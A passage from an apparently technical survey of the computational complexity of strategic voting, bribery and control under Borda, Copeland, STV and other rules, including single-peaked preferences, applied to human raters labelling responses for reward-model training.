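Finding two such ballots amounts to a number puzzle called Permutation Sum. Given whole numbers X₁ to X_q that add up to q(q+1), the task is to find two orderings of the numbers 1 to q whose sums, position by position, are X₁ to X_q. If we add 1 to each score that a ballot gives a rival, the example becomes the puzzle (5, 4, 3), and the successful ballots become its solution, (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved in 2004 that Permutation Sum is NP-complete.

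Davies and colleagues used this to prove that the Borda rule is NP-complete to manipulate for two raters with equal weights. Their proof turns any instance of the puzzle into an election with q+3 responses: the target p, one rival for each number, a very strong rival s and a weak response w. For some constant C, the honest ballots give

- C points to p
- C + 2(q+2) − Xᵢ points to rival i
- C + 2(q+2) points to s
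- at most C points to w.

The rest of the argument counts points.

1. First place is worth q+2 points, so p can reach at most C + 2(q+2). Response s already has that many. Both manipulators must therefore put p first and s last.
2. Rival i can then take at most Xᵢ points, and together the rivals can take at most q(q+1).
3. The remaining places on each ballot are worth 1 to q+1. Even if w takes the q+1 points on both ballots, the rivals receive 1 + 2 + … + q from each, which makes q(q+1) in total. This uses up their whole allowance, so w must take those places and rival i must get exactly Xᵢ.
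4. Each ballot now gives the rivals the numbers 1 to q in some order, and the two orders solve the puzzle. In the other direction, any solution to the puzzle gives a successful pair of ballots.

A fast algorithm for two manipulators would therefore solve Permutation Sum. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the same result, using the same puzzle, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. Their proof needs only three honest ballots, so the problem can be hard with just five raters. They could not extend it to a fixed coalition of three or more manipulators, for which hardness depended on a conjecture about a version of the puzzle with more orderings.

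With only two honest raters, manipulation is easy. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (Shen, Tang and Deng, 2020) shows that each manipulator can reverse one honest ballot and then move the target to the top. An honest ballot and its reverse give every response the same total, so all responses are tied until the manipulators promote the target. The successful pair in the table is an example. If one honest ballot counts for even slightly more than one vote, the problem becomes NP-hard. Shen and colleagues conjecture that, in general, it is hard exactly when the manipulators have less total weight than the honest raters. Most plausible coalitions of raters would have less weight.

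The Borda rule is computationally hard to manipulate partly because it gives every place a different point value. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) proved that, when raters have equal weight, a coalition's manipulation problem is in P for every scoring rule whose number of different point values stays fixed as the number of responses grows.

Hardness also requires many responses. With five responses and two manipulators, each manipulator has 24 ballots that put the target first, so a computer needs to check only 576 pairs. In *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems*, Yang and Guo (2013) found a two-manipulator algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 8 to the power of the number of rivals. Ignoring smaller factors, that is about 130 million steps for ten responses and 10^17 for twenty. They also showed that the two-manipulator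 problem is in P when ballots are single-peaked.

Even with many responses, manipulation is hard only when some rival can take fewer than m−2 points without beating the manipulators' favorite. Otherwise, the two manipulators can rank the rivals in any order on one ballot and in the opposite order on the other, which gives each rival exactly m−2. Betzler and colleagues concluded that the elections their proof produces don't resemble realistic ones.

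### When labels need not form a ranking

The proofs assume that each manipulator submits a ranking. Raters who label pairs one at a time don't have to give labels that fit a ranking, which makes the coalition's problem easy.

Suppose t manipulators with equal weights each label every pair, and always pick the target when it appears. Each pair of rivals then produces t wins, which the manipulators can divide between the two. They need a division that keeps every rival within its gap. Finding one is the same kind of problem as checking whether a sports team can still finish top of its league, and standard network-flow algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

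An even quicker test shows whether a division exists. Betzler and colleagues note that manipulators who submit rankings can succeed only if, for every j, the j smallest gaps add up to at least t·j(j−1)/2, because any ballot gives j rivals at least j(j−1)/2 points, even when they fill its last j places. For manipulators who label pairs freely, this condition is also sufficient, so they can find out whether the target can win by sorting the gaps and comparing the running totals with this bound.

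The best-known hardness result for the Borda rule doesn't cover equally weighted raters who label every pair separately. A developer could make it apply to them by collecting complete rankings or by rejecting any rater whose labels form a cycle.

### Raters with unequal weights

When manipulators have different weights, the Borda rule becomes hard to manipulate with only three responses. The weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 from the earlier Partition example show why. Suppose two honest raters, each with weight 9, submit the rankings x, y, p and y, x, p. This gives x and y 27 points each and p none. If all four manipulators put p first, p gets 36 points, so x and y can each gain at most 9 more without overtaking p. Each manipulator must give points equal to their weight to whichever rival they put second. These weights add up to 18, so the manipulators succeed only if they split the weights evenly,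 with 7 and 2 behind one rival and 5 and 4 behind the other. The same construction turns any instance of Partition into a manipulation problem.

Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm, in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, found how many candidates make weighted coalition manipulation NP-complete under several voting rules. The Borda rule needs three. Copeland and maximin need four, because with three candidates the manipulators never gain by casting different ballots from one another, so they can try each of the six possible rankings. Plurality never becomes hard, since every manipulator puts the target first.

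Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005) showed in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems* that, for scoring rules, weighted coalition manipulation is in P if all the places below first are worth the same number of points, and NP-complete otherwise. In effect, plurality is the only useful scoring rule for which the problem isn't NP-hard. When a rule also distinguishes between the candidates that a voter doesn't rank first, manipulators have to decide how to share points among rivals, and that decision can encode the Partition problem.

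These results depend on very large weights, although they seem more relevant to reward models than the results for two manipulators because they apply to few responses. Partition is easy when the numbers are moderate, because a computer can keep a table of every reachable sum and update it for each new number. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra point out that Partition is in P if the numbers are written in tally marks. For this reason, they found technical errors in some earlier hardness proofs, which had replaced one heavy voter with a huge number of single votes. The errors were easy to fix, but the fix required heavy voters.

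A rater's weight in reward-model training comes from the number of labels they supply, and the dataset lists each label separately. Suppose there are three responses and a thousand manipulators, each with a weight of up to a thousand. The table then has at most about a million entries, and the computer updates it a thousand times, which takes about a billion simple steps. The table grows quickly with more responses, but for any fixed number of responses its size remains polynomial in the number of labels. Unequal label counts therefore give a reward model little extra protection.

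A coalition may also care more about stopping a bad response than about choosing the winner. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm found that stopping a response tends to be easier. Under the Borda and Copeland rules, the problem is in P even with unequal weights. For each of the m−1 rivals g of the unwanted response, the manipulators test a ballot that puts g first and the unwanted response last. No other ballot would help g more against the unwanted response, so if every test fails, no manipulation can succeed.

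Uncertainty about the other ballots can make manipulation harder. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, under weak assumptions, if manipulation is hard for a weighted coalition with full information, it is also hard for a single voter who is uncertain about the other ballots. To learn whether a response has any chance of winning, that voter may have to work out whether some combination of the uncertain ballots would elect it, which is like solving the coalition's problem. Most raters face this uncertainty, but the theorem allows any correlation among the uncertain ballots, including ones that no real group of raters would produce. It also concerns finding the best possible ballot, and a rater with a rough idea of the other labels may gain from a lie that isn't the best one.

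### Rules that are hard for a single rater

Under some rules, manipulation is NP-hard even for a lone manipulator with full information. The best known of these rules is the single transferable vote, also called instant-runoff voting when it elects one winner. Each round eliminates the response with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choices. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete for a single voter.

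The greedy method fails here because putting the target first can be a mistake. Suppose a lone rater wants x to win and 17 other raters have already voted. Seven put x first, five submitted y, x, z, and five submitted z, y, x. If y and z tie for last place, the rule eliminates z.

- If the rater puts x first, y and z tie and z goes out. Its ballots pass to y, which beats x by 10 to 8.
- If the rater submits z, x, y, then y goes out instead. Its ballots pass to x, which beats z by 12 to 6.

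The rater helps x by choosing its opponent in the final round. With more responses, each elimination affects the next, and m responses can be eliminated in m! orders. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) reports that the best exact algorithm for a coalition takes time proportional to m! times the number of voters. It also cites an experiment suggesting that the difficulty of working out a strategic ballot can deter people from trying.

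The chess tie-breaking rule that Bartholdi and colleagues studied is hard to manipulate for a similar reason. When responses tie under the Copeland rule, this rule picks the one whose defeated rivals have the highest total Copeland score. A voter who moves the target up may accidentally improve its competitors' scores. Ranked pairs, which accepts majority results from the most to the least decisive and skips any that would create a cycle, is also NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate.

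Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule, both close relatives of the Borda rule, are two other examples. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the response with the lowest Borda score and recounts, while Nanson's rule eliminates every response below the average score in each round. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) proved that manipulating either rule is NP-complete for one manipulator. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. In the painkiller example, they choose d whichever ballot rater 3 casts.

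Ordinary reward-model training doesn't eliminate responses in rounds, so these results don't protect it. A developer could use an elimination rule to settle the ranking for each prompt before training, but raters would then have to rank every response. The rule would also give little protection when lists are short, since a lone rater ranking five responses can test all 120 possible ballots.

Some rules remain easy to manipulate even for coalitions. Schulze's rule compares responses by the strength of the chains of majority wins that link them. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proved that any number of manipulators can solve the manipulation problem for this rule in polynomial time, with equal or unequal weights.

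The table covers the problem of making a chosen response win, with full information, complete rankings and no shared axis. Where the table doesn't give a number of responses, the NP-hardness results hold only if that number can grow without limit.

| Rule | Manipulators | Weights | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | one | equal or unequal | P |
| Borda | two | equal | NP-hard |
| Borda | coalition | unequal | NP-hard from three responses |
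| Copeland | one | equal or unequal | P |
| Copeland | coalition | unequal | P for three responses, NP-hard from four |
| Maximin | one | equal or unequal | P |
| Maximin | two | equal | NP-hard |
| Maximin | coalition | unequal | P for three responses, NP-hard from four |
| Plurality | any number | equal or unequal | P |
| Schulze | any number | equal or unequal | P |
| Single transferable vote | one | equal | NP-hard |
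| Single transferable vote | coalition | unequal | NP-hard from three responses |
| Baldwin | one | equal | NP-hard |
| Baldwin | coalition | unequal | NP-hard from three responses |
| Nanson | one | equal | NP-hard |
| Nanson | coalition | unequal | NP-hard from four responses |
| Copeland with the chess tie-break | one | equal | NP-hard |
| Ranked pairs | one | equal | NP-hard |

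## Does a shared axis make Borda and other point-scoring rules easier or harder to manipulate?

Without a shared axis, weighted coalition manipulation is NP-complete under nearly every scoring rule, and under the Borda rule it is NP-complete with as few as three responses. A shared axis rules out many ballots, including ones that some hardness proofs need. When raters submit complete rankings, a shared axis makes some hard scoring rules easy to manipulate and leaves others hard, but it never makes an easy rule hard. With a shared axis, the weighted problem for Borda is in P with three responses and NP-complete with four or more.

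### What the coalition still has to decide

Brandt and colleagues proved that if a coalition can make a response p win under a scoring rule, it can do so with every manipulator ranking p first. On a single-peaked ballot, the responses ranked above p form an unbroken stretch of the axis next to p, all on one side. A manipulator can move p to the top and list that stretch below it, nearest first. The new ballot is still single-peaked, and p gains at least as many points as any rival.

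After that, the manipulator can only choose how to merge two fixed lists, the responses to the left of p and those to the right, each ordered nearest first. If c is the target in the painkiller example, the lists are b, a and d, e, and there are six ways to merge them. If the target is at an end of the axis, there is only one list, so only one ballot is possible. A coalition that wants e to win must submit e, d, c, b, a, so it only has to check whether that ballot works.

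A shared axis makes the coalition's problem easier to solve, but it can also make the coalition fail. Take the earlier coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2, which faced two honest raters of weight 9 with the rankings x, y, p and y, x, p. It made p win by ranking x second on half its weight and y second on the other half. Both honest ballots rank p last, so p must be at an end of any axis that fits them. If the axis is x, y, p, all four manipulators have to submit p, y, x, so they no longer need to work out how to split their weight. But y then gets 45 points and p only 36, so p loses.

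### Three responses

Suppose a rule gives α1, α2 and α3 points for first, second and third place. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, on a shared axis, weighted coalition manipulation is NP-complete if

α1 − α3 > 2(α2 − α3) > 0

and in P otherwise. Subtracting the same number from all three values changes nothing, so we can set α3 to 0. The problem is then hard when second place is worth something and first place is worth more than twice as much. The Borda rule, with 2, 1 and 0 points, is exactly on the boundary and is easy.

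Only the case where the target p is in the middle needs an argument. If the axis is a, p, b, no single-peaked ballot can rank p last. Under the Borda rule, every ballot therefore gives p at least one of its three points, so p has at least a third of the total, and a and b cannot both be ahead of p. If a is ahead of p, every manipulator should submit p, b, a, which gives a no points and puts b further behind p. If b is ahead of p, they should all submit p, a, b. Since all the manipulators cast the same ballot, only the sum of their weights matters. The same argument works whenever first place is worth at most twice as much as second, because p's score is then at least the average of its rivals' scores.

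Now suppose the points are 3, 1 and 0. Two honest raters, each with weight 45, submit a, p, b and b, p, a. This gives a and b 135 points each and p 90. If the coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 puts p first, p rises to 144, so a and b can each gain at most 9 points without overtaking p. Each manipulator must put a or b second, which gives that rival points equal to the manipulator's weight. The coalition must therefore split its weight into two groups of 9, and the only way to do that is 7 + 2 and 5 + 4. Faliszewski and colleagues turn any other instance of Partition into an election by using its numbers as the manipulators' weights. If the numbers add up to 2K, each honest rater gets weight 5K.

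The difficulty comes from a divided electorate. If first place is worth enough points, two opposing camps can both push their favourites past a compromise response. The coalition supporting the compromise then has two rivals to hold back, and each manipulator has to choose which one to work against.

### Four responses under the Borda rule

With four responses, a camp on one side can rank a middle response third, so the Borda rule no longer guarantees that response an average share of the points. Faliszewski and colleagues used this to prove that the problem is again NP-complete.

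The proof starts from a Partition problem whose numbers add up to 2K and uses those numbers as the manipulators' weights. The axis is w, x, p, y, and the manipulators want p to win. There are two honest raters.

| | w | x | p | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater of weight 11K: y p x w | 0 | 11K | 22K | 33K |
| Rater of weight 7K: x w p y | 14K | 21K | 7K | 0 |
| **Total** | 14K | 32K | 29K | 33K |

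The rest is counting.

1. If every manipulator puts p first, p gains 6K points and finishes on 35K. Then x can take at most 3K more and y at most 2K. Response w is too far behind to matter.
2. Only three ballots put p first and fit the axis: p, x, w, y; p, x, y, w; and p, y, x, w. The manipulators never need p, x, y, w, because p, x, w, y gives x the same points and y fewer.
3. Let u be the weight of the manipulators who submit p, x, w, y, and v the weight of those who submit p, y, x, w. Together, u + v = 2K.
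4. Response x gains 2u + v, which equals 2K + u. This must be at most 3K, so u is at most K.
5. Response y gains 2v, which must be at most 2K, so v is also at most K.

Both u and v must therefore equal K, so the coalition succeeds only if it can split its weight evenly. For the coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2, K is 9 and the honest raters have weights 99 and 63. The raters with weights 7 and 2 must cast one ballot, and those with weights 5 and 4 must cast the other.

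### Any number of responses

Brandt and colleagues extended the classification to every scoring rule. The main condition in their theorem describes when two opposing camps can both get a rival ahead of p.

Suppose the left camp ranks p in place i and the right camp ranks it in place j. For each unit of the left camp's weight, its favourite gains α1 − αi points on p. The strongest rival on the right loses at least αi − αi+1 points to p, since the left camp ranks everything on the right below p. The right camp has the opposite effect, with j in place of i. There is a balance of weights that puts both rivals ahead exactly when

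(α1 − αi)(α1 − αj) > (αi − αi+1)(αj − αj+1).

The camps need i − 1 responses on one side of p and j − 1 on the other, so i + j can be at most m + 1.

For the full theorem, let m be at least 2, and let h be (m − 1)/2, rounded down, plus 2. On a shared axis, weighted coalition manipulation is NP-complete in two cases:

- α2 > αh, and the inequality above holds for some whole numbers i and j greater than 1 with i + j ≤ m + 1.
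- α2 = αh and α1 > α2 > αm, and in addition either α2 > αm−1 or α1 − αm > 2(α2 − αm).

The problem is in P for all other scoring rules. The second case covers rules that give the same points to every place from second to just past the middle. With five responses, for example, h is 4, so second, third and fourth place are worth the same. In the P cases, the same ballot is best for every manipulator. In the NP-complete cases, the coalition can face two main rivals and have two useful ballots, each of which keeps down the score of a different rival.

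For the Borda rule, the inequality becomes (i − 1)(j − 1) > 1. It can't be satisfied with three responses, because i and j must both be 2 and the product is then 1. With four or more responses, it is satisfied by i = 3 and j = 2, which give a product of 2.

The veto rule gives a response one point from every rater who doesn't rank it last. On a shared axis, only the two end responses can come last, so with three or more responses, every response between the ends gets full marks and ties for first place. The target can win exactly when no honest rater ranks it last, so the manipulators have no strategy to compute. The problem is this easy because the veto rule barely distinguishes between responses on a shared axis. In the painkiller example, it could never choose between b, c and d, which would always tie for first place.

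The 3-veto rule gives one point to every response outside a rater's bottom three. Without a shared axis, the manipulation problem is NP-complete for five or more responses, but with one it is NP-complete for exactly five and in P for every other number.

With five responses, only the top two places on each ballot earn a point. Suppose two honest raters, each of weight 9, submit a, b, c, d, e and e, d, c, b, a, and a coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 wants c to win. The honest ballots give 9 points to every response except c, which gets none. The manipulators can give c 18 points by putting it first, but they must put b or d second. Each of these can take only 9 more points without passing c, so the manipulators again have to split their weight evenly.

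With six responses, the top three places earn a point. Both camps can deny c a point only if each ranks three other responses above it, which takes three responses on each side of c, or seven in all. More generally, the theorem implies that a rule which gives one point to each of a rater's top k responses, with k at least 2, is hard on an axis exactly when there are at least 2k + 1 responses. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that researchers often assume a problem stays hard as candidates are added, because one can always add dummy candidates that nobody likes. This assumption fails under 3-veto because an extra candidate also changes which places earn points.

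The table compares the results for weighted coalitions.

| Rule | No shared axis | Shared axis |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | P |
| Veto, three or more responses | NP-complete | P |
| Borda, three responses | NP-complete | P |
| Borda, four or more responses | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Points 3, 1, 0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| 3-veto, five responses | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| 3-veto, six or more responses | NP-complete | P |

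The results of Faliszewski and colleagues hold whether or not a tie counts as success, and even if the manipulators have to find the axis themselves.

### Ballots that leave some responses unranked

The easy cases can become hard again if raters may leave the responses they like least unranked. Menon and Larson (2015), in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery*, studied several ways of scoring such ballots, including one called round-down. Under round-down, unranked responses get the points for last place, the lowest-ranked response gets the points for next-to-last place, and each response above it gets the points for one place higher. Menon and Larson proved that with three responses and this scoring, the weighted problem on an axis is NP-complete for every scoring rule not equivalent to plurality or veto, including Borda.

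Short ballots give manipulators a choice even when the target is at the end of the axis. Suppose the points are 3, 2 and 0, and the order along the axis is p, a, b. With complete rankings, the only ballot that puts p first is p, a, b. If short ballots are allowed, a manipulator can also rank p alone, which gives p two points instead of three but reduces a's points from two to zero.

Suppose four honest raters, each of weight 9, submit the ballots a, b, p; b, a, p; b alone; and p alone. This gives a 45 points, b 63 and p 18. The coalition again has weights 7, 5, 4 and 2, which total 18. If manipulators of total weight u submit p, a, b and the rest rank p alone, p ends with 54 + u points and a with 45 + 2u, while b stays at 63. So p at least ties with b only if u is 9 or more, and with a only if u is 9 or less. The coalition must again divide its weight exactly in half.

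*Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015) found that the three-response Borda problem also becomes NP-complete under a different scoring method, which gives all tied responses the points for the best place they share. Suppose the axis is a, p, b. A rater who ranks only a gives it 2 points and the others 1 each, and a rater who ranks only b gives it 2 points and the others 1 each. With equal weight, one rater of each kind puts both a and b ahead of p, which is impossible with complete rankings that fit the axis.

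These results depend on what counts as a single-peaked ballot with ties. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) describes the increase in complexity as anomalous and studies the standard definition instead. Under that definition, a rater can be indifferent only between responses on opposite sides of the peak. A ballot that ranks a and leaves p and b tied would not be single-peaked.

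With short ballots, a shared axis can even make a rule harder to manipulate. Faliszewski and colleagues had invented an artificial rule with this property and conjectured that no natural rule has it. Their rule declares every response a winner if the ballots fit no axis, so without the restriction three manipulators can always succeed by casting ballots that fit no common axis. Menon and Larson then found a natural rule that has the property when ballots are short. It repeatedly eliminates the response with the lowest veto score, and manipulating it is in P without an axis and NP-complete with one.

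Reward-model training doesn't normally use either of these scoring methods. If a rater skips a pair, training has no label for it. A manipulator who picks p over every rival and skips all the other pairs gives m − 1 wins to p and none to its rivals. If only wins count, no other set of labels helps p more, so the manipulator has nothing to calculate. Skipped pairs also make the sampling uneven, so win totals predict the final scores less reliably. To get the hardness that Menon and Larson describe, a developer would have to give less weight to raters who skip comparisons.

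### Raters with equal weights

The hardness results above for scoring rules all use unequal weights. The Borda rule is NP-hard to manipulate without an axis, even for two raters of equal weight. When there is an axis, Yang and Guo found an algorithm for two manipulators, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of responses. The algorithm requires the target to win outright and fills both ballots from the top.

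1. Put the target first on both ballots.
2. Look at the nearest unplaced response on each side. If one of them can take the next place on both ballots and still finish behind the target, put it there on both.
3. If neither can, put one of them next on the first ballot and the other next on the second. If this would let either reach the target's score, the manipulators cannot succeed.
4. After such a split, each ballot lacks a response that the other contains. Put the missing response in the highest place where it still finishes behind the target, and fill any places above it with responses from the other side of the axis. If these run out or one of them would reach the target's score, the manipulators cannot succeed.
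5. When both ballots contain the same responses, return to step 2.

For example, suppose three honest raters rank the painkiller responses b, a, c, d, e and another three rank them d, e, c, b, a. Two manipulators want c to win.

| Ballots counted | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest ballots | 9 | **15** | 12 | **15** | 9 |
| Honest ballots, plus c b a d e twice | 13 | **21** | 20 | 17 | 9 |
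| Honest ballots, plus c b a d e and c d e b a | 11 | 19 | **20** | 19 | 11 |

With both manipulators' support, c finishes on 20 points, so b and d can each gain at most 4 more. Second place is worth 3 points, so neither can be second on both ballots, and the algorithm puts b second on one and d second on the other. On the first ballot, d can gain only one point because it gets 3 from the second, so it has to go fourth, and a goes third. Likewise, b goes fourth on the second ballot and e goes third. c then wins by one point. If both manipulators had cast the same ballot, b or d would have won.

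The algorithm works because it never needs to try alternatives. As with a lone rater, moving a response up to a safe place cannot spoil a solution. When neither neighbour can go next on both ballots, one neighbour must go on one ballot and the other on the second, and since the manipulators have equal weight, it doesn't matter which goes where. With three manipulators, this last step no longer works. If neither neighbour can go next on all three ballots, the coalition can put the left one on two ballots and the right one on the third, or the reverse, and the choice may affect whether it succeeds.

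Yang and Guo left the case of three or more manipulators open, and Elkind and colleagues listed it as an open problem in 2022. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (May 2025) noted that it was still open after more than a decade. That paper studies which candidates could win when information about voters on a line is incomplete. It points out that a hardness proof for one version of its problem under the Borda rule would also settle the manipulation question.

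The result for two manipulators extends to ballots that fit an axis only after groups of similar responses are merged. The width measures how large these groups have to be. In *Manipulation with Bounded Single-Peaked Width*, Yang proved that for two manipulators of equal weight under the Borda rule, the time needed to find a manipulation grows rapidly only with this width. For a fixed width, it is polynomial in the size of the election.

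The best-known hardness result for equal weights does not hold on a shared axis, and nobody has shown whether manipulation is hard for larger coalitions. This gap matters only for long lists of responses, because when the number of responses is fixed, a coalition with equal weights only needs to decide how many members cast each ballot. With five responses and the target in the middle of the axis, six ballots fit the axis and put the target first. A hundred manipulators can divide themselves among these ballots in about 97 million ways, which a computer can check quickly. Without the axis, 24 ballots put the target first, and there are about 5 × 10^24 ways to divide the manipulators among them.

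Even then, the coalition doesn't have to try every division. Yang and Guo showed that, without an axis, only the number of manipulators who put each rival in each place matters. When the number of responses is fixed, their method runs in time polynomial in the size of the coalition.

### How much the hardness depends on large weights

Manipulating the Borda rule on a shared axis has been proven hard only with unequal weights. The hardness also requires those weights to be very large, as it does without an axis. The standard problem allows such weights because its input gives them in binary, as Elkind and colleagues specify.

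In the four-response proof, a computer can still solve the Partition puzzle by listing the reachable totals, and this list grows no faster than the coalition's combined weight. There are about 10^18 ways to divide 60 raters into two groups, and the list would be that long only if their combined weight were also about 10^18. If weights are label counts, that is far more labels than any dataset contains.

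Large weights alone do not make manipulation computationally hard. When the list of responses is short, the coalition must also have many members, because a few manipulators can try every combination of ballots, whatever their weights. Yang and Guo give a method for weighted Borda manipulation whose running time grows exponentially with the number of manipulators and the number of responses, but not with the weights.

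Dividing the coalition's weights is also a hard problem only when the honest ballots leave the outcome within a narrow range. In the four-response example with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2, p finishes on 315 points and the coalition has no room for error. If p had one point fewer, no division of the weights would work, as simple addition would show. If p had five points more, the coalition could succeed by having the rater of weight 7 submit p, y, x, w and the other three submit p, x, w, y, and many other divisions would also work. In general, once the target's margin is about as large as the heaviest manipulator's weight, the coalition can start with everyone on one ballot and switch members to the other ballot one at a time until the target wins.

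Finally, the proofs assume that each manipulator casts a single ballot with their full weight, but in reward-model training a rater normally has more weight because they supply more labels. A rater who labels the same pair seven times can choose one response four times and the other three times. If the seven labels come from similar prompts instead, the rater can vary the answers across prompts, which makes the inconsistency harder to notice. A coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 could then act like 18 raters of weight 1, who can always split into two groups of 9.

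A developer can prevent this splitting by giving each rater a multiplier, for example by counting every label from a trusted rater three times. The rater then can't divide the multiplier between two responses. But multipliers like 3 or 1.5 are small, simple numbers, so a coalition can still solve the resulting problem with the same list of reachable totals.

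## What does a shared axis change for majority-based rules, run-offs, and attempts to bribe or select raters?

A shared axis removes only some of the computational barriers to manipulating point-scoring rules. The results are clearer for two other kinds of rule. If a rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, a coalition on a shared axis can usually work out its best ballots by adding up weights. Manipulating the single transferable vote remains NP-hard for weighted coalitions, even with three responses. People who recruit raters or choose responses can influence the result without casting a ballot, and a shared axis usually makes their calculations easier too.

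### Run-offs

The single transferable vote eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes in each round. Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, proved that weighted coalition manipulation under this rule is NP-hard for three or more responses, even when all ballots fit one axis. This was the first complexity result about strategic voting on a restricted set of preferences.

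The proof encodes Partition, as the proofs for scoring rules do. Suppose the axis is a, b, c and the coalition wants c to win. Its four members have weights 14, 10, 8 and 4, which are double the weights used in earlier examples. There are three honest raters:

- one of weight 53 submits b, c, a
- one of weight 36 submits a, b, c
- one of weight 36 submits c, b, a.

Response b is in the middle, so every ballot that ranks a first ranks b second. If the rule eliminates a, those ballots pass to b, which then beats c. The coalition therefore needs b eliminated in the first round, so a and c must both finish above b's 53. Each has 36 from the honest raters and needs at least 18 more, since the manipulators' weights are all even. Those weights total 36, so the coalition must split them evenly, putting 14 and 4 behind one response and 10 and 8 behind the other. The rule then eliminates b and passes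 its ballot to c, which beats a by 107 to 54.

For a general Partition problem whose numbers sum to 2K, the manipulators' weights are twice those numbers, and the honest raters have weights 6K − 1, 4K and 4K.

Under a scoring rule, a coalition never does worse by putting its target first on every ballot. Here, half the coalition has to put *a* first, even though *a* is at the opposite end of the axis from the target. Ballots can start with *a* or *c* and still fit the axis, so the axis doesn't determine how to divide the coalition.

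In this election, b wins unless the coalition splits evenly. Deciding whether a coalition can stop a response from winning is therefore also NP-hard, although it is easy under Borda and Copeland. With three responses, the single transferable vote gives the same winner as a run-off between the two responses with the most first places, so the results apply to both rules.

Like the proofs for scoring rules, this proof needs large, unequal weights. It also doesn't show that manipulation is hard for a lone rater when opinions share an axis. Bartholdi and Orlin proved that it is hard without a shared axis, but even that result seems to offer little protection in typical cases. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) sampled votes from several distributions and from real elections. In almost every election tested, a computer could easily find a successful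 manipulation for one voter or prove that none existed.

### Rules that elect the Condorcet winner

Copeland, maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs, Baldwin, Nanson and Kemeny all elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. If every ballot fits one axis and the total weight is odd, a Condorcet winner always exists, and it is the weighted median of the raters' peaks, so all these rules choose the same response.

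Response p is the median peak exactly when the raters with peaks to its left hold less than half the total weight, and so do those with peaks to its right. A manipulator who puts p first adds weight to neither side. So if any combination of the manipulators' ballots makes p win, p also wins when they all put it first, however they order the other responses. To find out whether it can make p win, a coalition only has to add up the honest raters' weight on each side of p and check that each sum is less than half the total weight.

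In the election above, the honest raters with peaks at a and b hold 89 of the total weight of 161. That is more than half, so the coalition cannot make c win under any of these rules. The coalition can make c win under the single transferable vote, because that rule may eliminate the Condorcet winner.

On an axis with odd total weight, the rules that elect the Condorcet winner therefore lose any computational hardness they had. This may not matter much, because the rule that picks the median peak is strategyproof on an axis, so even a rater who can easily compute the best ballot gains nothing by voting dishonestly.

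When the total weight is even, responses can tie, and the winner can depend on how the rule scores ties. Brandt and colleagues give an example with the axis a, b, c and two voters, who submit b, a, c and c, b, a. Response b beats a, and c ties with both. Under Llull, the version of Copeland that gives both sides a full point for a tie, b and c both win. If a tie earns less than a full point, b wins alone. The ranking below first place can then affect the result. A developer who trains on majority labels can avoid such ties by having an odd number of raters label each pair.

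Walsh gives two reasons to use other rules even when preferences are single-peaked. The Condorcet winner does not reflect how strongly people feel, and an outside constraint may make it unusable, in which case a full ranking is more helpful than a single winner. A reward model has to score every response, so its developer needs more than the winner anyway.

### Bribing and selecting raters

In *bribery*, an outsider rewrites some raters' ballots. The basic problem is to decide whether changing at most k ballots can make a chosen response win. In other versions, raters have different weights, or different prices that the outsider must pay from a fixed budget. The outsider could be a labelling firm's manager who tells some of the staff how to answer, or anyone who can edit labels during quality checks.

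In *control*, the outsider changes who or what takes part, for example by adding or removing raters or responses, but doesn't alter the ballots. Developers routinely make such choices for ordinary reasons when they recruit raters in one country rather than another, drop raters whose labels look careless, or decide which responses to collect labels for. The complexity results are about someone who makes these choices to get a particular outcome and knows how each rater would vote.

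Under majority-based rules, an axis makes the best bribes easy to find. Suppose 101 raters share an axis, with 60 peaks to the left of the target p and 41 at p or to its right. The outsider has to reduce the left group to 50, and can do this by paying any ten of its members to put p first. If raters have different prices, the outsider should pay the cheapest ten. If they have different weights but the same price, the outsider should start with the heaviest. Brandt and colleagues proved that these methods work for Llull, Kemeny, maximin and several other rules. Without an axis, all these versions of bribery are NP-complete for Llull.

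Without an axis, finding the Kemeny winner is NP-hard. Bribery is at least as hard, because bribery with a budget of zero amounts to checking whether the target already wins. With an axis, the Kemeny winners are the responses that beat or tie every rival, and a computer can find them by locating the middle raters. This makes Kemeny practical to use but also easy to attack.

Bribery stays NP-complete on a shared axis when raters differ in both weight and price. Suppose the outsider has a budget of 10 and must win over raters with a combined weight of at least 10. Of the three affordable raters, one has weight 7 and price 6, and the other two each have weight 5 and price 5. The first offers the most weight for the money, but paying that rater leaves only 4, which is too little to buy either of the others. The only solution is to pay the other two. Choosing whom to pay is the knapsack problem,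 which, like Partition, is NP-complete in general but easy when the numbers are moderate.

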